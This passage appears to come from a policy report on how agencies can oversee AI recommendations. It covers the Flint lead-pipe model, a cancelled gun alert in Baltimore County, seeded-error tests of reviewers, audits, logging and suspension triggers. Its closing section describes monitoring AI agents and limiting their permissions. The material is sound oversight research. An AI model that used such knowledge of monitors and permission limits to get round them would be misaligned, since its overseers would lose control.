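### Flint: setting aside a model that worked

Flint's officials made the opposite mistake, abandoning predictions that were usually right. In 2014 the city began taking its water from the Flint River without treating it to control corrosion. The water drew lead out of service lines, the pipes that connect houses to the main. The city had to find those lines before it could replace them, but its records were old and often wrong, and a crew generally had to dig to learn what a pipe was made of.

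In *ActiveRemediation*, Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) describe how they estimated the probability of hazardous pipe at every house that nobody had yet checked. They used the city's data on each property, such as the building's age, value and location and any old records of its pipe, along with crews' findings at houses they had already dug up. From these, the software learned which combinations of facts tended to go with lead. It combined two models. One built many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by those before it, and the other used findings at some houses to inform predictions for others nearby. The city could send crews to the likeliest addresses, and their findings went back into the software.

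As with bail decisions, errors in this procedure can go unnoticed, because nobody learns what kind of pipe lies under the houses where crews do not dig. Abernethy and colleagues therefore also inspected houses where the model's predictions were less certain, using a cheaper method in which a truck exposes a short length of pipe with water jets and a vacuum.

In 2017 crews dug at 8,833 houses and replaced 6,228 lines, or just over 70%. The city then brought in AECOM, a large engineering company, to manage the work. *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (Madrigal, 2019), published in The Atlantic, reported that AECOM stopped using the predictions. Mayor Karen Weaver, facing pressure from residents, wanted the company to dig across all the city's wards and at every house on the blocks it selected. In 2018 crews dug at 10,531 houses and replaced 1,567 lines, or about 15%.

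Boston's restaurant inspectors also passed over better predictions, but they did so one visit at a time. Flint stopped using the model, which left no recommendations to reject, so its decision would not appear in an override log.

### Were the residents wrong to object?

Residents had good reasons to distrust a list that skipped their homes. Officials had assured them that the water was safe when it was not. If a crew replaced a neighbour's pipe but not theirs, they had to trust a calculation they could not see. That calculation could also be wrong about their home. Among 1,000 houses with a 5% chance of lead, about 50 have it, and the model's accuracy on other houses does not help those families.

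Digging up a whole block treats neighbours alike and shows each of them what their pipes are made of. But families elsewhere who have lead pipes must wait while crews dig up copper ones. If the city plans to check every house eventually, the model affects only the order of the work, so the fairness argument for ignoring it is much weaker. Flint could have published a date by which it would check every home, used the predictions to choose which came first, and set aside some crews for residents who asked for an early inspection. That would have addressed the fear of being left out while keeping most of the model's benefit.

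The fall from 70% to 15% overstates what the city lost by dropping the model, because crews had already replaced many of the easiest lines to find. Crews had replaced nearly 11,000 lines in total by July 2025, when Michigan reported that the replacement programme was complete. They replaced 6,228 of these in 2017, so at most about 4,800 remained after that year. Even a perfect model could therefore have found lines in no more than about 45% of the 10,531 digs in 2018.

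So a large part of the fall was probably unavoidable. The rest is still substantial, since 15% is only a third of what perfect targeting could have achieved. Up to 3,200 more households might have had a hazardous line replaced in 2018, although a real model would have missed some of them and some owners might have refused a dig. The comparison also can't separate the effect of dropping the model from that of the mayor's instruction to cover whole blocks, because the two changes came together.

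Jacob Abernethy and Eric Schwartz, who led the modelling, later founded BlueConduit, a company that sells such predictions to other cities, so they have a financial interest in the story that Flint did well with the model and badly without it. This calls for more caution about the explanation than about the counts, which record what crews found in the ground. Flint never ran an independent test, which would have assigned some blocks at random to the model's order and others to the city's own, then compared how many hazardous pipes crews found per hundred digs.

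Local pastors and an environmental organisation had sued over the city's water, and in a 2019 settlement Flint agreed to use the model again in deciding where to dig. The city reversed its override only under legal pressure from outside, just as an environmental group had to raise the missing hearing in Kingsland.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice and had been eating a bag of crisps. Omnilert software, which scans the school's camera footage for guns, flagged him as possibly armed.

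The school district's safety department reviewed the alert, confirmed that there was no weapon and cancelled it, according to a letter to families from the principal, Katie Smith. But Smith had missed the cancellation, BBC News reported in *Armed police handcuff teen after AI mistakes crisp packet for gun in US* (2025). She told the school's police officer about the alert, and he called the local precinct for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen and searched him before establishing that he had no weapon.

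By the measures in this report, the reviewers performed perfectly, because they received one wrong recommendation and overrode it. Omnilert said that the process had functioned as intended. An audit of the reviewers' decisions would miss the failure, which came afterwards. The alert had reached someone who could act on it by another route and who did not know that it had been overridden.

In a treatment plant in advisory mode, rejecting a recommended dose is enough to prevent it. But the school's alert sent a frightening claim to several people at once, and each of them could call for help without waiting for the review. It makes sense to allow this, because people could die during a two-minute delay if the gun were real. A principal who hears of a possible gun and does nothing also takes a far greater personal risk than one who makes an unnecessary call.

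A school that wants both speed and protection from false alarms has to send any cancellation as quickly as the alert and to all the same people. The cancellation should be just as conspicuous, and anyone about to call the police should first check whether the alert is still active. If police are already on their way, the officers have to receive the reviewer's finding and the picture that prompted the alert. The district could test this by staging a false alert and timing how long the cancellation takes to reach each person who could still send armed responders.

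## How an agency can examine recommendations and test its reviewers

Explanations of an AI system's reasoning often fail to help people catch wrong advice, and wrong advice still misled doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Reviewers seem to do better when they can compare a recommendation with something independent of it, such as their own earlier judgement or the original records. An agency can test whether its reviewers catch errors by planting wrong recommendations for them to review. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from doctors and online volunteers judging single recommendations, so it may not apply to a permit office or a control room. There is much less evidence on AI agents.

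### Finding hazards before deployment

An agency can't design a useful review until it knows which mistakes the review has to stop. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applies a method from industrial safety engineering to Avola, software that helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that experts have derived from benefits law, and the caseworker makes the final decision.

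The method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as wrongly denying someone benefits.
2. Map who controls what, from the city council down to the caseworker and the software, and what feedback each of them receives.
3. Take each control action, such as approving a recommendation, and ask how it could lead to a loss. It might not happen when someone needs it, happen when nobody does, come too late or go to the wrong place.
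4. Write out scenarios in which these failures combine with bad conditions to cause a loss.

Six people from the city, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups helped draw the map in two three-hour workshops. In one of the resulting scenarios, a resident's official record is out of date, so Avola applies the right rule to incorrect information. The caseworker accepts the result because the software supposedly just implements the law, and the resident loses benefits. The resident's complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible. If nobody pools such complaints, the city never sees that the same outdated data is causing many of them.

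These are possible failures, and de Troya and colleagues found no evidence of rights violations in the city's documents. But the city's impact assessment tracked no error metrics and described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached". The analysis points to cheap safeguards that a general promise of human review would not include, such as showing the date of each record on the caseworker's screen and counting complaints by cause.

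Avola was already in use when the researchers studied it, but an agency could do the same analysis from a design. The third step would have led Baltimore County to ask what happens if a cancelled gun alert doesn't reach everyone who received the original. The method depends on who attends. Ombudsman staff found the map foreign to their work, which starts with the person affected, and one of them noted that the link between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on it.

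### Which recommendations reach a reviewer

Agencies can save time by having people review only the outputs that the software is unsure about. The rule that selects these cases then matters more than the reviewers' skill, as an experiment in Yorke's *Beyond accuracy* (2026) illustrates. Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups that differed in details such as the wording of the instructions. Accuracy, measured against human coders, was between 68.2% and 70.3% for all eight. She then applied the same hypothetical rule to each set-up, flagging any answer with a confidence score below 0.99. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers, depending on the set-up.

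The table scales two of her set-ups to an office that receives 400 outputs a day.

| | Default set-up | Model reasons before answering |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs sent to a reviewer | 144 | 4 |
| Wrong outputs in total | 122 | 126 |
| Wrong outputs that no reviewer sees | 42 | 124 |

Both offices could truthfully say that a person reviews every uncertain case, but even a perfect reviewer in the second office could correct only two errors a day.

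The size of the gap partly reflects how Yorke extracted the scores. When the model reasoned first, the software sometimes read the score before the model reached its final answer. But an agency could easily overlook such a technical detail, and it would not show up in the accuracy figure. Yorke did not test any reviewers.

Running the software several times and reviewing only the disagreements has a similar weakness. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one, so this rule would have sent none of them to a reviewer. Leaving out the disputed questions also raised the default set-up's reported accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels. An agency should ask a vendor how many cases an accuracy figure excludes. It should also recheck its selection rule after every change to the model or its instructions, and send reviewers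 a random sample of the outputs the rule would let through.

### A review procedure and the time it takes

A careful review of one recommendation could go like this:

1. Read the source records and write down a provisional decision.
2. Open the recommendation and compare the two.
3. If they differ, look for the fact that explains the difference.
4. Decide, and record a reason that names that fact.
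5. Pass the case to a second reviewer if it is an override or the stakes are high.

A reviewer who handles 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. If the full procedure takes eight minutes, 400 cases need more than 53 hours of work, or nearly seven reviewers. A single reviewer could follow it for 30 cases in four hours and would then have 39 seconds for each of the other 370. The benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles took about 37 seconds a question, and most of them got the answer wrong when the chatbot did.

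*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how error detection rises with effort, using an AI model as the reviewer. The model checked drafts that might contain one wrong figure, and could look up lines in the company's accounts. It caught a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. Whenever it looked at the line that exposed an error, it fixed the error. People sometimes look at an error and miss it, so their results would probably be worse. Both human and AI reviewers need enough time to open the records that would expose an error.

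One reviewer cannot realistically review 400 recommendations carefully. An agency in that position has to hire more reviewers, accept some low-risk recommendations without individual review and audit them later, or buy a system that issues fewer recommendations.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they can accept an answer. The simplest makes the reviewer commit to a judgement before seeing the recommendation. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), they reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do.

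Forcing functions do not always work. *Who Does What?* cites a study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in 373 people's judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among participants who get little enjoyment from effortful thinking. The result is discouraging for using forcing functions with risk scores, because judging a patient's risk of violence is more like screening a report of child abuse than most laboratory tasks are. The paper also cites work in which forcing functions may have made automation bias worse.

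The main drawback is the time it takes, because the reviewer has to do the whole task before getting any help. People also dislike it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which users found the most effective designs frustrating.

An agency can usefully record reviewers' first judgements, before they see the AI's recommendation, in a sample of cases, because a log of final decisions alone doesn't show which judgements the advice changed. Suppose the agency later establishes the right answer in 200 of these cases, and finds that after seeing the advice, reviewers changed 30 wrong judgements to right ones and 12 right judgements to wrong ones. The advice helped on balance, and the agency can study the 12 cases in which it made the decision worse.

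### Written reasons

A colleague can check a reason that names a fact, such as "analyser reads 0.4 above handheld test", but not one that says only "professional judgement". Requiring reasons only for overrides can backfire, because it makes agreeing with the recommendation the easier choice. A civil society participant in the Avola study raised this possibility, suggesting that caseworkers short of time might have to justify themselves in writing to quality-assurance staff whenever they departed from the software's recommendation.

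Requiring reasons for acceptances as well as overrides removes that bias but takes more time. At one minute each, reasons for all 400 recommendations would take 6.7 hours. Requiring them for every override but only a random 5% of acceptances would take 20 minutes, plus a minute per override. The reviewer should not know which acceptances will need a reason until after deciding.

### Source data and explanations

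AI-written explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice. In a randomised study of clinicians, predictions from a systematically biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3%, according to *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* notes that explanations did not fully offset the harm. *Who Does What?* cites research which found that explanations led people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers were.

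Other experiments had the opposite result. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Both groups were given suggested solutions. Full explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than partial explanations, which left people to fill in the gaps.

The results are consistent if an explanation helps only when it makes an answer easier to check. Anyone can check the length of a proposed path by adding up its segments, but a doctor cannot quickly confirm why a model suspects a disease. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

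This is a reason for a city to put the source next to each claim. A permit reviewer who reads "the rear setback is 12 feet" should see the part of the drawing that shows that measurement, along with the rule that sets the minimum. A paragraph on why the software considers the plan compliant would be less useful and possibly harmful. Most of the extra work is in the software, which has to keep a link from each claim to its source.

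A warning about a particular case may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on the average judgement of three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the advice (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the accuracy figure. Half the advice was wrong, so the lights had far more errors to flag than they would in most offices. A green light on wrong advice could also make a reviewer less careful.

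### A second reviewer

Two reviewers can catch more errors than one, but they can also wrongly override more correct recommendations, depending on whether either can override alone. The table continues the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, with reviewers who each catch 40% of errors and wrongly override 4% of correct recommendations. It assumes that the two reviewers make their mistakes independently.

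| Arrangement | Errors corrected (of 50) | Correct recommendations spoiled (of 950) | Wrong decisions left | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| One reviewer | 20 | 38 | 68 | 1,000 |
| Either of two reviewers can override | 32 | 74 | 92 | 1,942 |
| A second reviewer must confirm each override | 8 | 2 | 44 | 1,058 |

Requiring a second person to confirm overrides leaves the fewest wrong decisions and adds only 58 reviews. Allegheny County did something similar when it required a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory "investigate" flag. But confirmation also blocks most of the first reviewer's correct overrides. Letting either reviewer override corrects 24 more errors but wrongly overrides about 73 more correct recommendations, so it is better if missing an error is more than three times as bad as overriding a correct recommendation. That could easily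 be true of a decision to leave a child at home.

Real reviewers don't make independent mistakes, especially if the second can see what the first decided. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) measured how much AI reviewers' mistakes overlap by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Human reviewers' mistakes may overlap differently, but additional readers of the same document could also miss what it leaves out. A second reviewer helps most by starting from a different source, as the water superintendent and the planning staff could have done in Kingsland.

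### Training on known failures

People with general training in AI can still be misled by wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Those who received correct advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9%, while those who received wrong advice in three of six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Scores differed even though the doctors could choose whether to consult the chatbot. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented a larger drop.

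Having reviewers practise on a system's actual failures seems more promising, though the support is mostly expert advice. Darapaneni and colleagues include known-wrong cases in competence training for overseers, and the sepsis review recommends simulations with deliberately wrong recommendations.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Experience helped more here than it did for the benefits caseworkers, but it didn't prevent a large drop. A vendor's demonstration in which everything works resembles those first ten mammograms.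 To avoid building trust the same way, an agency could start training with errors from its own trial period and let staff practise finding the record that exposes each one.

### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

Suppose an agency plants 30 wrong recommendations in its reviewers' queue over a month, and the reviewers override 12. The detection rate is 12 ÷ 30 = 40%, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 25% to 58% (using the standard Wilson formula). If the reviewers overrode 120 out of 300, the interval would narrow to about 35% to 46%. An office with ten reviewers could reach 300 by giving each of them 30, which would measure the office's rate fairly well but each reviewer's rate only roughly.

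The test takes only 36 minutes of review time, at 72 seconds for each of 30 seeded recommendations. These are too rare among the month's 8,000 recommendations to change what reviewers expect.

The agency has to choose the errors with care:

- **They should resemble real ones.** The hazard analysis and past complaints are good sources.
- **Some should be omissions,** given what Litvak's systems missed.
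- **The reviewer must be able to find them.** *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of AI overseers separate from Yorke's paper of almost the same name, always included the evidence that exposed each error, so that missing information could not excuse a miss. An agency might plant a few errors that the screen does not reveal as well, and count them separately, to see whether reviewers look further.

A test also has to record what reviewers did about an error they noticed. In *EduPanel* (2026), human experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings for planted errors and 17% for correct assessments, so many seem to have noticed a problem without changing their rating. If they had overridden every assessment they disagreed with, review would have reduced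 errors only if the AI was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time.

Such tests are still rare, even at AI companies that rely on human reviewers to catch what automated monitors miss. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws to measure how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers, and says that no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

A seeded error could reach the public. If a reviewer approves a planted ticket, for example, the city might mail it. The software can prevent this by giving each seeded case a tag that the reviewer can't see, then cancelling the case after the reviewer decides but before the city acts on it. The agency should try this with harmless cases first and make sure that a seeded case can't send notifications by another route, as the gun alert did in Baltimore County. The tag could still fail, so an agency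 shouldn't seed errors in a live queue where one mistake could injure someone. Reviews of chlorine doses and child abuse reports are better tested in a simulator or with invented cases. In breast imaging, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* used synthetic patients to study clinicians and AI together without risk to anyone. The same approach would let an agency supply the proof that Green wants before adoption.

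Staff may also see the tests as a trap. Telling them that tests happen, but not when, is fairer than keeping the tests secret. The warning may make them more alert than usual, which would inflate the measured rate, but the extra alertness would be good if the tests continued.

### Auditing approved decisions

An audit can find mistakes that the agency did not think to include when it seeded errors to test how reviewers respond. In an audit, someone who was not involved in the original decisions takes a random sample of the approved ones and works each one out again from the records.

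If an audit of 300 random decisions finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance that all 300 decisions were correct would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make that chance even smaller. Dividing three by the sample size gives approximately the same limit.

An error rate of 1% would still mean 1,000 wrong decisions a year at an agency that makes 400 decisions a day over 250 working days. The conclusion that the rate is below 1% also assumes that the auditor catches every error in the sample. If the auditor catches only half, the agency can conclude only that the rate is below about 2%. A type of permit that makes up 1% of cases will appear only about three times in the sample, so the agency should sample rare but risky categories separately.

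Audits are useful for catching errors that are too rare for a reviewer to stay alert to. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries in which 1.47% contained invented content and 3.45% left something out. A reviewer might read 60 summaries before seeing one with invented content, but an audit of 300 would almost certainly find at least one.

The two tests are more useful together. If an audit finds errors in about 1% of approved decisions and the detection rate is 40%, the system was wrong about 1.7% of the time before review. Review would do more harm than good if the false override rate exceeded about 0.7%. These figures are rough because they assume that reviewers catch real errors as often as seeded ones.

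### What to log

The Florida League of Cities' *Records Retention and Logging Guidelines for AI Use* gives a reasonable minimum for what a city should record: the tool and its version, the date and department, the purpose of the request, whether the output fed into an official decision, whether it involved sensitive data, and who reviewed and approved it. The city should keep outputs that support a decision for as long as it keeps the records of that decision. The guide warns that a vendor may delete chat logs automatically after 30 days, which would be a problem if the logs are public records.

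These entries show who approved a recommendation but not how they reviewed it. The guide's list leaves out the time spent on the review and whether the reviewer overrode the recommendation. For recommendations that affect people or equipment, an agency should also keep the recommendation as the reviewer saw it, the records they opened, the final decision, the reason for it, and what happened afterwards. It should follow up a sample of overrides as well as acceptances. If it checks only acceptances, it will find the errors reviewers missed but not the correct recommendations they overrode.

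Review time is easy to log but often misread. An approval after four seconds shows that the reviewer did not wait for a key record that takes ten seconds to load. An approval after 20 minutes may mean that the reviewer worked carefully or took a phone call. If managers reward long reviews, staff will leave cases open on the screen.

The agency also needs a record of the system itself. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a "Model and System Dossier" covering each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Yorke proposes adding which cases the evaluation left out, the rule for sending outputs to review, and a plain list of what nobody has tested. A log that nobody analyses has little value, and Gaube and colleagues stress that oversight must be explicitly assigned to someone.

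### Override targets

If a manager sets a target for logged overrides, reviewers may have to reject correct recommendations to meet it. Suppose the target is 5% and the system is wrong 1% of the time. A reviewer with 400 recommendations must override 20 when only four are wrong, so at least 16 correct ones will be rejected. People sometimes reject correct recommendations even without a target. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* cites clinical studies in which experts dismissed up to 16% of correct AI outputs.

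An agency should set no target for the override rate, high or low, and should treat an unusual rate as a reason to look at the cases. If it wants a standard for its reviewers, it can set one for the detection rate and the false override rate together. A reviewer who rejects everything would fail on false overrides, and one who approves everything would fail on detection. Speed targets also need caution. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that overriding should not hurt a reviewer's career when throughput is measured, so an office that counts cases per day has to allow for the extra minutes an override takes.

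### When to suspend the system

An agency should decide what will make it stop using a system before it starts, because by the time something goes wrong, staff may depend on it. The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to suspend them under specified risk conditions, as Yorke notes, but most agencies will have to set their own. Reasonable triggers include:

- one serious error of a kind that the hazard analysis said review would stop
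- an audit that finds more errors than chance can explain
- a detection rate too low for review to justify its false overrides
- a significant change to the model, its instructions or its data that nobody has tested
- a backlog that cuts the time per case below the agreed minimum
- missing logs

The audit trigger should be a specific number of errors. Suppose the agency tolerates a 1% error rate and audits 300 decisions a month. At that rate, it should expect three errors a month and would find seven or more in only about 3% of months. If the true rate rose to 3.45%, the omission rate in the clinical summaries, it would find seven or more in about nine months out of ten. A suspension threshold of seven errors would therefore cause few false alarms and usually catch a rise of that size within a month or two.

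Caputo proposes that the law require new procedure when a model update in effect amends the rule an agency applies, much as it would if the agency amended the written rule. A city could adopt a simpler version by rerunning its seeded-error tests after every significant update and keeping the system in a test environment until it has the results.

An agency can suspend an AI system for only some of its work. If the errors all come from one permit type, staff who have kept in practice can process those permits by hand while the agency keeps using the system for the rest.

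### Reviewing an agent's steps and limiting its permissions

A reviewer can check an AI agent's plan before the work starts, selected steps during the work, or the result. Ghosh and colleagues tested prompts for reviewing plans on 214 people recruited online. For each of five writing tasks, participants saw an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained an error. One of these, a plan for tidying up a city council's minutes, left out an essential step.

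One group answered questions about what each step of the plan assumed. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises and a fourth did neither. The assumptions group accepted faulty work less often than the "what if" group, but not significantly less often than the group with no prompt. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of judging the work correctly than the group with no prompt. Participants rated doing both exercises as most helpful, but it did not significantly improve accuracy. An agency should run its own test before relying on either prompt or on what staff say helps them.

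An agent can also make mistakes while carrying out a sound plan. In the leak-detection example, "look up the pipe record" is a good step, but the agent can still retrieve the record for the neighbouring pipe. Showing the manager every action would bring back the approval fatigue that Anthropic measured. It would be better for the agent to pause where a mistake would be serious and wouldn't be visible in the finished work. In this example, it could pause after the lookup and show the record's street address beside the sensor's location, which the manager can compare in seconds. To test this check, the utility should plant errors in the lookups as well as in finished work orders. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* similarly recommends seeding flaws across all of an agent's activity, because automated monitors may never pass some problems on to a person.

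The same paper proposes measuring the delay from an agent's action to the warning, from the warning to the review, and from the review to the fix. Suppose these take 1, 15 and 4 minutes, and the agent acts every 10 seconds. It will take another 120 actions before someone corrects the first. A surge of warnings would lengthen the delay.

Permission limits work without waiting for a reviewer, and they leave fewer actions for a stop command to halt. The leak agent needs to read the map database but not change it. It can draft work orders but not send them, and it can order parts up to a daily total. The utility can enforce these limits through the agent's accounts and credentials, which is safer than relying on an instruction the agent might misread.

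Narrow permissions leave staff to do the steps the agent cannot. A utility can add permissions one at a time, starting with actions it can easily reverse, when seeded tests and audits of that step support the change. Evidence from other organisations will be of limited help for now. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, most work on overseeing AI, including agents, consists of conceptual arguments or controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.
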